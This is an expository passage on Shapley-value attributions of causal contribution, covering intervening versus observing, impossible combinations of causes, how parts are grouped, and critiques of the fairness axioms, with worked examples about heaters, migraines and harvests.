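A cause's intrinsic contribution can also depend on equations that no experiment on the cause could check. Suppose a message bit $X$ and a random key bit determine an encrypted bit $Y$, which is 1 only if the message and key differ. If both bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the intrinsic contribution of $X$ to $Y$ is half a bit. But a model in which $Y$ is a coin toss predicts the same results, even when somebody sets $X$, and gives $X$ a contribution of zero. Janzing and colleagues reply that the message did contribute to the encrypted text, as anyone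 who obtained the key could confirm. That is convincing for encryption, where the key exists, but less so when nobody knows whether anything like a key exists.

Like other measures that divide up variation, this one gives a perfect thermostat no credit.

### Setting a variable or observing it

Shapley values can also explain why one particular outcome was higher or lower than average. The worth of a set of variables is then the expected outcome when they have their actual values, minus the average outcome. The answer depends on whether someone sets those values or merely observes them:

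$$E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]\quad\text{or}\quad E[Y\mid X_S=x_S].$$

The woman who gets migraines has a 90% chance of one on a day when she is deficient in potassium and eats a banana, compared with 26% on average.

| What is fixed | Chance of migraine if observed | Chance of migraine if set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Banana | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Deficiency | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

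With observed values, the banana's share of the increase is about $\tfrac12(0.39+0)=0.20$, and the deficiency gets the other 0.44. With set values, the banana gets 0 and the deficiency gets the whole 0.64. Only the second split is causal, because eating bananas doesn't affect her migraines.

Observed values are still useful for prediction, so someone using a food diary to predict her migraines should pay attention to bananas. Arrow cutting also requires the analyst to know what happens in combinations of causes that never occur, and observed values don't.

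### Combinations that could never work

Sampling random orders makes every number of intact parts equally likely. In an analysis with 151 parts, about half of the imaginary patients therefore have more than half of their parts destroyed. Patients in a stroke study are unlikely to resemble them, so the predictor has to extrapolate far beyond its data, and averaging its predictions won't correct a systematic error. Kaufman and colleagues recognised that biologists can disable only a limited number of parts at once and said the method needed further work to allow for this.

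Another way to avoid impossible combinations is to exclude some orders. In 2020, for example, Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed a version that can exclude orders in which an effect comes before its cause. For the trains, this gives 4 to A and 1 to B, the same as their intrinsic contributions. This approach gives up the symmetry axiom, since a part's share can now depend on where it comes in the permitted order.

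### What counts as one part

Describing a part as two parts can change everyone's share. Suppose an analyst lists the first heater as a burner and a fan, both of which it needs to work:

| How the two heaters combine | First heater's share as one part | Burner and fan together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either heater is enough | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Both heaters are needed | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Nothing about the heating has changed. Toba and colleagues mention a related problem with their map, whose regions follow anatomy and may combine several functional units.

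Defenders can use a variant by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, which divides the outcome among groups first and then within each group. The first heater keeps its half in both cases, and the burner and fan get a quarter each. But someone has to decide which parts form a group, and in studies of the brain, that grouping may be what the researchers are trying to find out.

The values also depend on what replaces a disabled part. So far, we have assumed that a disabled heater stays off. Suppose instead that it switches on at random half the time, independently of the other. With both heaters disabled, a cold room is then comfortable 75% of the time if either heater is enough, and 25% if both are needed. Enabling both raises this to 100%, and dividing the gain equally gives each heater 0.125 if either is enough and 0.375 if both are needed. With this baseline, the Shapley value does distinguish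 redundancy from joint necessity.

### Do fairness axioms suit causes?

Efficiency makes sense for money, because a group can't pay out more than it earned, but the effects of separate causes can add up to more than the whole outcome. If both heaters are needed, losing either one removes all of the household's comfort. A heater's value of one half is the average of two situations, one in which repairing it achieves everything and one in which repairing it achieves nothing, so it doesn't describe the effect of any actual repair or breakdown.

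Additivity is reasonable when performance can be added up, but the results then depend on the choice of scale. Suppose fertiliser doubles a harvest, irrigation triples it, and both together multiply it by six. If the untreated harvest is 1 tonne, fertiliser alone adds 1 tonne, irrigation alone adds 2, and both together add 5, an interaction of +2 tonnes. On a logarithmic scale the interaction is zero, because each treatment multiplies the harvest by the same factor with or without the other.

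Kaufman and colleagues defend the axioms as well suited to biological data and value the unique answer they provide. The Shapley value can also be justified without additivity. In 1985 the economist Peyton Young proved that it follows from efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a part's share depend only on what it adds to each set of other parts. That last requirement suits a causal measure because it ties a part's share to the results of adding or removing it. Young's proof still assumes efficiency, though, which is the axiom with the weakest causal justification.

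Fakhar and colleagues defend Shapley values without appealing to fairness. They point out that each term in the average is the result of an intervention, which fits Woodward's account of causation, and that testing a part in every combination reveals effects that lesioning it alone would miss if another part compensated. This is a good argument for lesioning parts in combination, but it doesn't show that the Shapley formula gives each combination the right weight. The Banzhaf index uses the same interventions with different weights.
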